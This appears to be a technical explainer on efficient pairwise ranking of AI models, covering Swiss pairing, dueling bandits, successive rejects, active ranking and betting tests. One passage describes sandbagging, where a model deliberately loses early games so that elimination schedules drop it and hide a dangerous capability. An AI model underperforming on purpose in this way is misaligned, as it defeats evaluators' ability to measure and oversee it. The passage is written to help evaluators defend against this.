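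Son and colleagues rank models with knockout tournaments. They draw a new random bracket for each prompt, and the winner of each comparison advances. Later rounds therefore increasingly pair strong models with each other, while many weaker ones drop out of each bracket after one comparison. Nineteen models need 18 comparisons per prompt, against 171 in a round-robin. Redrawing the bracket makes this much sounder than a single knockout, because nearly every pair of models meets over 500 prompts and a Bradley-Terry fit can use all the results.

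With GPT-4o as the judge and 500 prompts, the knockout ranking had a rank correlation of 0.970 with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Comparing each model with a fixed reference opponent gave 0.964. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the correlations were 0.933 for the knockout and 0.912 for the fixed reference. The knockout did slightly better with slightly fewer comparisons, but these results do not show how much accuracy it loses compared with a full round-robin.

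All these methods concentrate on close matches, where a single strength per model may describe the results least well. Xu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 Turbo judged sets of three models inconsistently, for instance because its preferences formed a cycle. This happened on 4% of the instructions when the three models were far apart in strength and on 8% when they were close together. Some of that inconsistency arises because the judge does not choose reliably between similar answers, which would not be a problem in a game with a clear winner.

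### The weakness of a chain

A schedule that only ever matches neighbours measures long distances badly. Suppose ten models are almost equal and the evaluator plays each one only against the next in line. There are nine pairings, so a budget of B games gives B/9 to each. Every game carries information of 0.25, so the estimated gap between two neighbours has a variance of 9/(B × 0.25). The gap between first and last is the sum of nine such estimates, and their errors add up:

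9 × 9/(B × 0.25) = 81/(B × 0.25).

A round-robin spreads the same B games over 45 pairings. The first and last models play only B/45 games against each other, but they also share eight opponents. Each shared opponent provides an indirect comparison with half as much information as the direct one, because it has two sources of error instead of one. The direct games and the eight indirect comparisons together provide five times as much information as the direct games alone, so the variance is 9/(B × 0.25). The chain's variance is nine times that of the round-robin, and its standard error is three times as large.

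When models are equally strong, the estimated gap between neighbours has a variance of 9/(B × 0.25) in both the chain and the round-robin. The chain therefore measures neighbours no more precisely than the round-robin does, and it measures every other pair less precisely.

This is an extreme case, and real Swiss schedules mix the models much more. In the eight-model tournament above, every model met three others, and the matches formed loops instead of a line. If all eight had been equally strong, the variance of the estimated gap between two models would have been 22% higher on average than in a round-robin with the same number of games, and 45% higher for the worst-measured pairs. In a chain of eight, the worst pair would have seven times the round-robin variance. The two-round joke tournament, which had unexpectedly wide intervals, probably falls between a good Swiss schedule and a chain.

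Large differences in skill favor Swiss pairing over a round-robin, because most round-robin games then have a predictable winner. The table gives the standard error of the estimated skill gap between the first and last of ten evenly spaced models after 1,800 games.

| Elo points between neighbours | Chain | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 25 |
| 200 | 86 | 95 |
| 400 | 128 | 234 |

With 200 points between neighbours, the chain is already slightly ahead. With 400, the round-robin would need more than three times as many games to catch up. A field of leading models with a few stragglers contains both situations at once: the leaders are close enough that they should all play each other, while their games against the stragglers are mostly wasted. (These figures take the schedule as fixed beforehand. Choosing opponents by earlier results can also inflate the spread of the ratings.)

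### Pairing by uncertainty

Instead of assuming that close matches are best, the evaluator can calculate which game would reduce the uncertainty most. Chatbot Arena described an early rule of this kind in 2024. It chose each pairing at random, with a probability proportional to

σ/√g − σ/√(g + 1),

where g is the number of votes the pairing already has and σ is the estimated standard deviation of one vote. The expression is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the pairing's standard error. A pairing with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as an equally close one with 400.

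In practice the rule evens out the vote counts more than it favours close contests. If σ is √(p(1 − p)), the number of votes in each pairing ends up proportional to σ^0.4, so an even pairing gets only about 1.9 times as many votes as one where one model wins 99% of the time. This suits a rule that targets win rates, since a lopsided win rate is easy to measure but still needs some votes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, choose pairings by Fisher information about the models' strengths. The information from all the games so far forms a matrix with a row and a column for each model (except one, whose strength is fixed to set the scale), and the inverse of that matrix holds the variances of the estimated strengths. Two standard criteria reduce the matrix to a single number to improve. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances, which favours a short confidence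 interval for each model, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) notes in a related setting. D-optimality maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the joint confidence region, the set of all combinations of strengths that the results leave plausible.

For the Bradley-Terry model, D-optimality leads to a simple rule. One more game between models i and j multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) × V, where V is the current variance of the estimated gap between them. The best next game is therefore the one with the largest value of

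p(1 − p) × V.

The first factor is largest for even matches, and the second is larger when the gap between the models is less certain. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies the same criterion to choosing training data for reward models, describes it as a balance between exploring and avoiding trivial comparisons. Suppose one pairing is even and its gap has a standard error of 30 Elo points, while in another the stronger model is expected to win 90% of games and the standard error is 60. The scores are 0.25 × 30² = 225 and 0.09 × 60² = 324, so the lopsided pairing goes first, whereas a rule based only on closeness would choose the even one.

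The same score also fixes the problem with the chain. When ten equal models have played only their neighbours, V is nine times as large for first against last as for any two neighbours, and p(1 − p) is the same for all pairs, so the rule would immediately match the first model with the last. If neighbours were 400 Elo points apart, p(1 − p) for first against last would be practically zero, so the rule would keep matching neighbours. The evaluator does not need to know in advance how far apart the models are, but the rule does need some initial games to estimate their strengths roughly.

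Liu and colleagues report that their method gave more information per comparison and more reliable results than existing ways of choosing pairs, on both simulated and real data. An evaluator whose models differ widely in price could also divide each pairing's score by the cost of a game, so that an expensive pairing has to be correspondingly more informative to be chosen.

Both criteria use the Bradley-Terry model to predict how informative a game between two AI models would be. If a weak model tends to beat one particular strong model, the fitted strengths will imply a lopsided pairing that would reveal little, so either criterion will seldom select the games that could show the fit is wrong. In the Game Arena poker matches, a schedule based on fitted strengths might have missed GPT-5 mini's winning record against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

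## Dueling bandits: spending the budget on finding the strongest model

Swiss pairing is designed to rank the whole field, so it gives every model the same number of games. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is strongest has little use for a game between two models that already look weak. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Duel-Evolve* that comparisons are most informative between candidates that could still be the best. "Dueling bandit" algorithms build on this idea by repeatedly picking two options, observing which one wins, and using the result to pick the next two.

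*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) was motivated by search engines that have K ways of ranking pages and need to learn which one users prefer. Users can't reliably score a list of results, but if the engine mixes the results of two methods, their clicks show which method they like better. Each mixed list is a duel, in which method i beats method j with a fixed but unknown probability. An adversarial capability test has the same form, with models in place of ranking methods and games as the duels.

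The Interleaved Filter algorithm picks a random option as the first champion and plays it against all the remaining options in turn. It drops any option that the champion beats with enough confidence. If an option beats the champion with the same confidence, it replaces the champion. An improved version then also drops every option that was trailing the old champion, even if the evidence against it is weak. The process ends when one option is left.

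### Three meanings of "strongest"

Yue and colleagues assume that the options have a true order and that, in any pair, the higher-ranked option is more likely to win. Without that assumption, "strongest" can mean at least three things. A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model more than half the time. A Copeland winner is a model that beats the most opponents, however narrowly. A Borda winner is a model with the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate against the others.

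The table shows the percentage of games that the model in each row wins against the model in each column.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Opponents beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 65 | 45 | 3 | 55 |
| B | 45 | – | 80 | 90 | 45 | 2 | 65 |
| C | 45 | 20 | – | 60 | 55 | 2 | 45 |
| D | 35 | 10 | 40 | – | 55 | 1 | 35 |
| E | 55 | 55 | 45 | 45 | – | 2 | 50 |

There is no Condorcet winner here, because every model loses to at least one other. A is the Copeland winner, and B has the highest Borda score because it beats C and D by wide margins. If A beat E 55% of the time, A would be the Condorcet winner, but B would still have the highest Borda score. Whenever a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the Copeland winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the AI model with the greatest strength satisfies all three definitions.

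*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) looked for a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model head to head, in seven sets of human votes between AI models covering text, images, video and search. All seven sets had one, although only three had a consistent order from top to bottom. In one set of votes on image generators, the top model beat its seven rivals between 60% and 74% of the time, while three models below it formed a cycle with win rates of 51% and 52%, which could easily be chance. This is encouraging for evaluators who want to find a single strongest model. However, people were voting on finished outputs, and models that play against each other may be more prone to cycles at the top.

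### Double Thompson sampling, step by step

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, developed an algorithm that looks for a Copeland winner. Thompson sampling means drawing random values that are plausible given the results so far, then acting as if they were true. The algorithm does this twice per game, once for each player:

1. For each pairing, it calculates an optimistic win rate for each side: the observed share of wins plus a margin that shrinks as the pairing gets more games. It then counts how many opponents each model could beat on these optimistic figures, and keeps only the models with the highest count.
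2. It draws a random win rate for every pairing from a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is after the wins and losses so far. The first player is the model, among those kept in step 1, that beats the most opponents in this random table.
3. It draws a new set of win rates for games against the first player. The second player is the model with the highest drawn rate, leaving out any that have already clearly shown that they beat the first player.
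4. The two models play, and the algorithm adds the result to its record.

Because the draws are random, the algorithm explores less as evidence builds up. If a model leads its opponent by 6 games to 4, the algorithm draws a win rate below 50% for that model about 27% of the time and acts as if the opponent were stronger. At 60 to 40, this happens only about 2% of the time.

Wu and Liu show why step 1 is needed with the example of a model that beats every other model 50.1% of the time, and a second model that loses to it but beats all the others every time. Without step 1, the algorithm could keep choosing the second model for a long time, because it beats more opponents in most random tables. With step 1, the algorithm drops the second model once the two have played enough games to show that it can't beat every opponent. Wu and Liu note that the Borda score might be a better definition of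 "best" in such a case. An evaluator would probably agree, since detecting the 0.1-point edge would take hundreds of thousands of games.

### Regret and pure exploration

Double Thompson sampling, like most dueling-bandit algorithms, minimises regret, which is the total loss from using inferior options while learning. Yue and colleagues define the "strong" regret of a duel by taking the best option's chance of beating each of the two players, subtracting 50% from each, and adding the two margins. If the best option would beat the players 60% and 70% of the time, the strong regret is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Their "weak" regret counts only the smaller margin, the one against the better player, which is 0.1 here.

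Regret makes sense for a search engine because every duel shows results to a real user. Once the engine has found the best ranking method, it should use that method for both halves of the list, which adds no regret. Wu and Liu therefore designed their algorithm so that it eventually plays the winner against itself. For an evaluator, a game between a model and itself uses as much of the budget as any other game and gives no information about which model is strongest.

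An evaluator needs pure exploration, in which only the final choice matters. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) illustrates how this differs from minimizing regret with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed, so regret during the trial matters. A cosmetics company can test its products and then sell only the best one, so only its final choice matters.

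An algorithm that is very good at minimising regret is poor at confirming its choice, because it gives each inferior option only about log T of the first T plays. Increasing the total from 10,000 plays to a million gives each inferior option only about 50% more. Audibert and colleagues cite a proof that, for such algorithms, the expected gap between the best option and the final choice can shrink no faster than polynomially as the budget grows. With pure exploration, the gap can shrink exponentially.

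The difference also appears in practice. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compared a design built to identify the best option with two dueling-bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and relative upper confidence bound, in an experiment with 120 possible pairings. The identification design picked the best option almost every time after a few thousand comparisons and stopped substantially earlier than the other two. Three simpler designs had not stopped after 30,000 comparisons.

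Double Thompson sampling can still be useful for exploration if the evaluator bans games between a model and itself. Karlekar and colleagues use a version of it to choose among a language model's candidate answers, with the same model as judge. They replace the separate beta distributions with a single Bradley-Terry fit, so each duel gives information about other pairings. Their system reached 94% on a set of mathematics questions, 20 points above the best alternative. However, it also writes new answers based on the leading ones, so the pairing rule may account for only part of the gain.

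### Successive rejects

A simple way to use a fixed budget is to turn the dueling problem into an ordinary bandit problem. Each "play" of a model is one game against an opponent drawn at random from all the other models, so the chance of winning a play is exactly the model's Borda score. Since each model now has its own average, any algorithm for ordinary bandits can search for the highest one.

Successive rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, is one of the simplest. It divides the budget into phases. In each phase, all the remaining models get the same number of plays, and the algorithm then drops the one with the lowest share of wins. The last model left is the answer. With K models and n plays, each surviving model has had

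(n − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)), rounded up,

plays by the end of phase k, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). For ten models, L is 2.43.

With a budget of 1,000 plays, the algorithm drops the first model after each of the ten has had 41 plays. It drops the next seven, one at a time, when the remaining models have had 46, 51, 59, 68, 82, 102 and 136 plays each. The last two get 204 plays each. The total is 993 because the formula leaves some room for rounding. The first phase alone takes 410 plays because all ten models are still included.

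The chance of ending with the wrong model is at most

K(K − 1)/2 × exp(−(n − K)/(L × H)),

where H measures how hard the problem is. It is the largest value of i/Δᵢ², with Δᵢ being the gap in average score between the best model and the i-th best. Suppose one of the ten models beats each of the others 70% of the time, and the others are equal. The best model's Borda score is then 22 points higher than theirs, and H is about 200. With 1,000 plays, the formula gives a value above 1, so it guarantees nothing, although the real chance of error is well under 1%. It takes about 3,400 plays for the formula to guarantee an error rate of 5%. The formula is still informative about how error shrinks as the budget grows. Audibert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of K.

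With ten models and 1,000 games, this version of successive rejects has almost no advantage over a round-robin. It gives the last two models 204 games each, if each game counts only for the model it was scheduled to test. A round-robin of 990 games gives every model 198, because each game counts for both players. The advantage grows with the number of models. With 20 models, the last two get about 1.6 times as many games as they would in a round-robin of the same size, and with 100 models they get about five times as many.

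A better schedule counts each game between two surviving models toward both models' totals, while still having each survivor play all nine opponents about equally often. Giving each finalist the same 204 games then takes about 670 games in total. A round-robin would need 1,020 games to give every model that many.

To find the model with the highest Borda score, the evaluator has to keep playing some games against models that are already out of contention. Having the survivors play only each other would save more games, but it would change what the score measures. In the table above, suppose the evaluator drops the model with the lowest true average in each phase, then recalculates the averages against the survivors alone. D goes first, then C. B beat both of them heavily, so without them its average falls to 45%, the lowest of the remaining three. B goes next, and E beats A in the final.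 E wins even though it is neither the Copeland winner nor the model with the highest Borda score.

### Giving every model the same test items

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) improves on successive rejects for ordinary benchmarks, where each model answers questions by itself. Its method, Synchronized Successive Rejects, gives all the surviving models the same questions. Language models often get the same questions right and wrong, so a hard batch lowers all their scores and affects the differences between them less.

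Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If they get separate random questions, the variance of the difference in their scores is 0.42 per question. If they get the same questions and agree on 90% of them, the variance falls to 0.10, so the same precision takes about a quarter as many questions. Lyu and colleagues prove that their method's guarantee improves as the models become more similar. Across 15 standard benchmarks, the method had a lower average error rate than every alternative they tested, and they report that it can find the best model with a third of the evaluation budget.

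In an adversarial capability test, the equivalent of a question is an opponent and a starting position, such as a deal of cards, a secret to protect or a computer system to defend. An evaluator can give every surviving model the same set of these pairs. The saving will probably be smaller than for written questions, because two games that start the same way can soon diverge.

Studies of other bandit methods report larger savings on benchmarks. The method in *On Speeding up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou et al., 2025) found the best option with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. The method in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) often came very close to the best for 1% to 2% of the full cost. It gives each candidate an index that is higher if the candidate looks promising, has an uncertain score or costs little to test, and it always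 tests the candidate with the highest index next. With 1,500 candidates per subject, it did substantially better at low budgets than methods that ignore cost, including Synchronized Successive Rejects.

These percentages are a poor guide to savings in a tournament of ten models. Xie and colleagues had 1,500 candidates, each combining one of 15 models with one of 100 prompt wordings, and they measured savings against testing every candidate on every question. An algorithm can skip far more tests when the field is large and has many near-duplicates.

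### When some games cost more than others

Gharat and colleagues work with duels directly and assume that a Condorcet winner exists. Each model has a known price, and a game costs the sum of the two players' prices. They aim to find the winner with a chosen chance of error at the lowest average cost.

To show that a model is not the Condorcet winner, it is enough to find one opponent that beats it. For a model m and an opponent that beats it, the evidence that one game provides per unit of cost is

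d(p, ½) / (cost of the game),

where p is m's chance of winning and d(p, ½) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)), which is zero for an even pairing and grows as it becomes more lopsided. The best plan finds the opponent with the highest value for each losing model and plays those pairings only. For ten models, that usually means nine pairings instead of 45.

Their three-model example shows how prices change the plan. X beats Y 63% of the time and Z 65%, while Y beats Z 60%. If all the models cost the same, the best plan gives 57% of games to X against Y, 43% to X against Z, and none to Y against Z. If X costs four times as much as each of the others, X against Z gets no games and Y against Z gets 63%. Eliminating Z takes more than twice as many games against Y as against X, but each costs 2 units instead of 5. A game between two weaker models can therefore be worth playing if it is the cheapest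 way to rule one of them out.

The evaluator does not know the win rates in advance, so Gharat and colleagues use a "track-and-stop" rule. It plays every pairing once and calculates the best plan from the results so far. It then plays the pairing furthest behind its share in the plan, updates the plan and repeats. If any pairing has had fewer than √t games after t games in total, the least-played pairing goes first, which protects against dropping a model after a few unlucky results. The rule stops once the results are more probable if the leading model is best than if any rival is, by a margin large enough to bring the chance of error below the chosen limit. As that limit approaches zero, the cost approaches the theoretical minimum.

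Gharat and colleagues tested the rule in simulations based on four of their sets of human votes. It cost between 2.4% and 5.9% less than the same rule without prices, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all four cases. A round-robin that balances the cost of each pairing was much more expensive, at 3.4 times the rule's cost in one set, 4.7 times in another, and more than ten times in the other two. Most of the saving therefore came from adapting the schedule to the results rather than from taking prices into account.

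A simpler stopping rule, which ends the test as soon as one model's confidence intervals against all the others lie entirely above 50%, cut the average number of comparisons by a further 4% to 48%. All these figures are for an allowed error rate of one in ten billion, which makes the tests very long and gives the algorithm plenty of time to adapt.

On a typical evaluator's budget, the rule would have much less room to adapt. With ten models, the requirement of √t games per pairing takes up every game until the total reaches 2,025, so an evaluator with 1,000 games would be playing a round-robin. With 20 models, the first 36,100 games would be a round-robin. An evaluator could relax the requirement, but would then have less protection against bad luck. The guarantee also depends on there being a Condorcet winner. For the five models in the table above, the simpler stopping rule would probably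 run forever, because it stops only when it finds a model that beats all the others.

### What the evaluator gives up

Any method that concentrates its plays on the strongest models measures the weakest ones poorly. In the example with 1,000 plays, the first model that successive rejects drops has a 95% interval of about 15 percentage points either way. It drops the second after only five more plays, so the order in which it drops them is weak evidence of which is worse. The differences in strength between dropped models are just as uncertain, and their recorded averages tend to be too low. Ranking all the models requires a different allocation of plays, which active ranking provides.

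Successive rejects can also eliminate a strong model early through bad luck, and it never brings a model back. Suppose the best of ten models beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the others are evenly matched. The algorithm has about a 3% chance of dropping the best model in the first phase, and could also drop it in any later phase. Audibert and colleagues describe a similar failure in another of their algorithms, which can stop playing the best option after a run of abnormally poor results. Because it then collects no new results for that option, it never corrects the mistake.

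Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, could exploit the same weakness. Yue and colleagues and Wu and Liu all assume that win rates stay constant, which is false if a model plays badly on purpose for a while. Suppose a model could win 70% of its games but wins only 20% of the first 41. If the other nine models are equal, successive rejects will almost certainly drop it in the first phase. In a round-robin of 200 games per model, it would win about 60% overall and probably still come first. Neither design would detect a model that underperforms throughout.

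This risk matters most when the evaluator is looking for a dangerous ability, because a model that hides its strength is the one the search should find. As a precaution, the evaluator can reserve some of the budget to retest the dropped models. In the ten-model example, playing 20 new games for each of the eight models that missed the final would take 160 games. A model that had won 20% of its early plays and now won 14 of 20 would deserve further testing.

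## Active ranking: ordering all the models with a stated chance of error

Successive rejects stops playing a model as soon as it looks unlikely to be the best. An evaluator who wants to rank every model can instead use active ranking, which stops playing a model only when its place in the order is clear. It uses games for the comparisons that are still in doubt, and it ends when the chance of any mistake in the order is below a chosen limit, such as 5%. As in any fixed-confidence design, the evaluator cannot guarantee the number of games in advance.

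### Random opponents

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, developed an algorithm that ranks models by Borda score. It assumes that games are independent and win rates constant, but it does not need the Bradley-Terry model. It repeats these steps:

1. Every unsettled model plays one game against an opponent drawn at random from all the other models. Its share of wins so far estimates its Borda score.
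2. The algorithm calculates a margin of error, m, which shrinks as the rounds go on.
3. It settles a model's place once the model's share of wins is more than 4m away from those of the unsettled models just above and just below it. Settled models get no more games of their own, although others may still draw them as opponents.

With n models, t rounds so far and an allowed chance of error δ, the margin is

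m = √(ln(125 × n × ln(1.12t)/δ) / t).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every unsettled model's share of wins stays within m of its true Borda score in every round. Step 3 requires a gap of 4m because each share may be off by m, and the wrong model may currently occupy the neighbouring place. If the budget runs out early, the evaluator can still report the models settled so far with the same guarantee.

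These margins are very cautious. With ten models and an allowed error of 5%, the algorithm needs about 20,000 rounds to separate two models whose observed scores are 10 points apart. With the narrower margins Heckel and colleagues used in their own experiments, it would need about 830. In a simulation with five options, even narrower margins kept the error rate below the stated limit.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of games needed for a full ranking is

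Σ 1/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is the gap between model i's Borda score and the nearest other score. Heckel and colleagues prove that, when no pairing is too lopsided, every algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least this many games, up to the same kinds of factor.

The four models from the first section have Borda scores of 70.7% (A), 65.0% (B), 33.3% (C) and 31.0% (D). The terms in the sum are about 310 each for A and B, and 1,840 each for C and D, so C and D need about six times as many games. The sum is 4,300, compared with 7,350 for a schedule that gave all four models as many games as C and D, so active ranking saves about 40%. To find only the top two, the evaluator can measure each model's gap to the boundary between B and C, which reduces the saving to about 10%. If all the gaps between neighbours were equal, active ranking would save nothing on a full ranking, because every model would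 be equally hard to place.

### Whether the Bradley-Terry model saves games

An algorithm can try to save games by assuming that one strength per model determines all the win rates. Heckel and colleagues prove that, even when this assumption is true, it reduces the number of games needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that all the win rates stay some distance from 0 and 100%. They conclude that the assumption usually isn't worth the risk of being wrong.

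But the theorem ignores constant factors, which matter a lot when games are limited. For Bradley-Terry models with win rates between 37.5% and 62.5%, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 4,000. The choice of opponents alone can noticeably change the number of games needed. By the 95% rule used earlier, an evaluator needs about 2,400 direct games to show that C beats D in the four-model example. With random opponents, C and D need about 3,100 games each, or 6,200 in all. Direct games are enough only if the evaluator assumes that the winner also has the higher Borda score, as the Bradley-Terry model implies.

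The condition on win rates matters too. If the stronger of any two models always wins, sorting ten models takes at most 25 games. Heckel and colleagues' algorithm would still need about 6,700, even with the narrower margins, because it has to average out the luck of drawing strong or weak opponents. Pairings between AI models are often nearly this one-sided, as most were in the Game Arena chess ratings.

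In simulations where the task was to find the best of ten options, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two methods designed for Bradley-Terry data, unless some win rates were close to 100%. When Heckel and colleagues replaced a fraction of the win rates with random numbers, their algorithm's error rate stayed low, while the other two methods failed much more often.

### Ranking by sorting

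Sorting algorithms that compare two items at a time can also rank models. Merge sort splits the models in half repeatedly until each list holds one model, then merges the lists in order. To merge two ranked lists, it matches their top models. The winner takes the next place in the combined list, and the loser plays the next model from the winner's list. If one list is A, C and the other is B, D, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, so the combined order is A, B, C, D.

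Merge sort needs at most about n log₂ n pairings for n models. The exact maximum is 25 of the 45 possible pairings for ten models, 69 of 190 for twenty and 573 of 4,950 for a hundred. *A Merge Sort Based Ranking System for the Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that sorting cut annotation by up to 70%. A related method in *Decentralized Arena* (2026) first gives each new model a rough position, then refines it. The system ranked 66 language models, which also acted as the judges, and reached a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements.

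Sorting mostly skips the easy pairings. Any sorting method has to match every pair of neighbours in the final order, because the evaluator can't tell from other results which of the two is stronger. Neighbours are the closest in strength, so these pairings take the most games to decide. Merge sort also never rechecks a result, so one wrong result can misplace several models. The evaluator therefore has to play each pairing until the winner is reasonably certain.

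### Testing by betting

Calculating a 95% confidence interval for one model's win rate against another after every game, and stopping when it excludes 50%, produces too many wrong verdicts because each check is another chance for luck to produce a false one. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 3% to 4% of runs when the evaluator checked the results once at a planned time, and in 30% to 51% of runs when the evaluator checked 200 times.

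An anytime-valid test avoids the problem. In the usual construction, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on model A before each game. The gambler picks a number ν between 0.5 and 1. A win for A multiplies the wealth by 2ν, and a loss multiplies it by 2(1 − ν). With ν = 0.8, the factors are 1.6 and 0.4. If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth can't rise above 1.

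The test declares A the stronger model when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of error, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5%. If A were no better than B and the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, stopping there would give an average wealth above 1, which is impossible. So the evaluator can check the wealth after every game without raising the error rate.

A second gambler bets on B in the same way. The table follows both through ten games.

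| Game | Winner | Wealth of the gambler on A | Wealth of the gambler on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | A | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 3 | B | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 4 | A | 1.64 | 0.10 |
| 5 | A | 2.62 | 0.04 |
| 6 | A | 4.19 | 0.02 |
| 7 | A | 6.71 | 0.01 |
| 8 | A | 10.74 | less than 0.01 |
| 9 | A | 17.18 | less than 0.01 |
| 10 | A | 27.49 | less than 0.01 |

After game 10, the first gambler's wealth is above 20, so the test stops and selects A as the better model. If A had lost that game, the gambler's wealth would have dropped to 6.87 and play would have continued.

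Bet size affects how quickly the test ends, but not its error rate. If A's true win rate is 55%, a gambler with ν = 0.8 typically loses about 14% of their wealth per game, so the test will probably never identify A as the better model. Their wealth tends to grow only if A wins more than 66% of games. Khosravi and Huo found the same problem in a simulation of six models with closely spaced accuracies. After 20,000 questions, a gambler who always staked 25% of their wealth had detected only 7 of 15 true differences. Averaging the wealth of five gamblers, with stakes from 3% to 50%, raised the number detected to 14.

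Wealth grows fastest when ν equals the true win rate p. The average number of games is then roughly

ln(1/α) / (p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))).

For α = 5%, this gives about 600 games at a win rate of 55%, 150 at 60%, 36 at 70% and 8 at 90%. In practice, an evaluator has to learn the best bet during testing, which takes extra games.

Sorting adds little once the evaluator plays each pairing only until it is decided. Suppose ten models are spaced 100 Elo points apart. Neighbours need about 75 games on average, and playing that many for all 45 pairings would take about 3,400. Stopping each pairing when its own test ends cuts the total to about 1,050. Any sorting method must still compare the nine pairs of neighbours, which account for about 680 of those games, so it can save at most about another third.

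### Choosing pairings and prompts together

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) combines a sorting method with a betting test. The sorting method picks two models to compare. The test then collects preferences between their answers until one gambler reaches the threshold, and the sorting method uses the result to pick the next pair.

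The method also chooses which prompts to use within each pairing. Another language model predicts which of the two models will win on each prompt, and the method favours prompts with a clear predicted winner. To avoid bias, it multiplies the wealth by the prompt's normal probability divided by the probability with which the method chose it, so a prompt drawn twice as often as normal gives a factor of a half. Bad predictions slow the test down but do not raise its error rate.

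The benefit depends on how much the prompts differ. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, where the better model wins 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other, for an average of 75%. An evaluator who knew these rates would do best to use the 90% prompt 58% of the time, but this would save only about 9% of the comparisons. In practice, the method needed fewer comparisons than choosing prompts at random in 57% to 59% of trials. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that choosing questions at random could sometimes beat adaptive rules when testing a single model.

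The method also gives different pairings different values of α, because lowering α adds more games to a close pairing than to an easy one. Suppose the evaluator can allow a total error of 10% across two pairings with win rates of 55% and 70%. Splitting it equally takes about 630 games on average, while allowing 9.4% for the close pairing and 0.6% for the easy one takes about 530. If only the total error matters, the best α for each pairing is proportional to the expected difficulty of deciding it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add a second limit to reflect that reversing two nearly equal models does little harm. They estimate the win rates from a pilot of 20 comparisons, which they include in the total number of comparisons.

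They tested the method by replaying existing preferences from three datasets: LMArena, PPE (a smaller set of votes from Chatbot Arena) and UltraFeedback. Each table entry gives the ranking's quality, followed by the share of the available data the method used. Quality is the share of preferences that favour the higher-ranked model, averaged across all pairings. A random order scores 50%.

| Method | LMArena (46 models) | PPE (19 models) | UltraFeedback (17 models) |
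|---|---|---|---|
| Heckel and colleagues' algorithm | 59.8%, using 72.9% | 57.4%, using 51.8% | 65.4%, using 64.8% |
| Quicksort, same α for all | 61.9%, using 15.0% | 58.4%, using 29.7% | 74.9%, using 11.5% |
| Merge sort, same α for all | 60.8%, using 14.4% | 59.2%, using 28.1% | 75.0%, using 12.2% |
| Quicksort, adaptive α | 61.0%, using 9.7% | 59.3%, using 21.8% | 74.7%, using 6.8% |
| Merge sort, adaptive α | 60.1%, using 9.7% | 58.3%, using 21.7% | 74.5%, using 7.6% |
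| Quicksort, adaptive α, random prompts | 61.3%, using 13.4% | 58.6%, using 27.1% | 74.8%, using 11.9% |
| Bradley-Terry fit | 62.6%, using 100% | 59.8%, using 100% | 75.0%, using 100% |

(Quicksort compares every model with one chosen model, splits the field into those that won and those that lost, and repeats the process within each group.)

Adaptive quicksort used a small fraction of the data and ranked the models almost as well as the full Bradley-Terry fit. The gap was largest on LMArena, where quicksort's ranking was 11.0 points better than chance, compared with 12.6 points for the full fit.

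Heckel and colleagues' algorithm did worst on all three datasets while using far more data, but this is weak evidence about how well it would do with enough games. PPE has fewer than 100 preferences per pairing, so each of its 19 models has fewer than 1,800 results. Even with the narrower margins, that is enough to separate two models only if their Borda scores are at least about 7 points apart. The algorithm therefore probably could not have settled where most of the models rank.

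### What the guarantee covers

If the values of α for all the pairings add up to at most δ, the probability that the sorter makes no wrong comparison is at least 1 − δ. The low percentages in the table do not reflect how many comparisons such a guarantee would need, because the versions with the same α for all pairings allowed a 5% chance of error in each one. Merge sort can request up to 213 pairings for 46 models, so limiting the chance of any error in the whole ranking to 5% would require an α of about 0.02% per pairing and nearly three times as many comparisons in each. The adaptive versions let α rise to as much as 99%, where a single win is usually enough to end the test.

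The test can also run out of data before either gambler reaches the threshold. In separate trials on single pairings, the method picked the correct winner 92% of the time on LMArena, 86% on PPE and 97% on UltraFeedback. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the lower PPE figure to the dataset's small number of preferences. An evaluator running live games could keep playing, but the test might never end if the two models are equally strong. A practical design therefore needs a maximum number of games per pairing.

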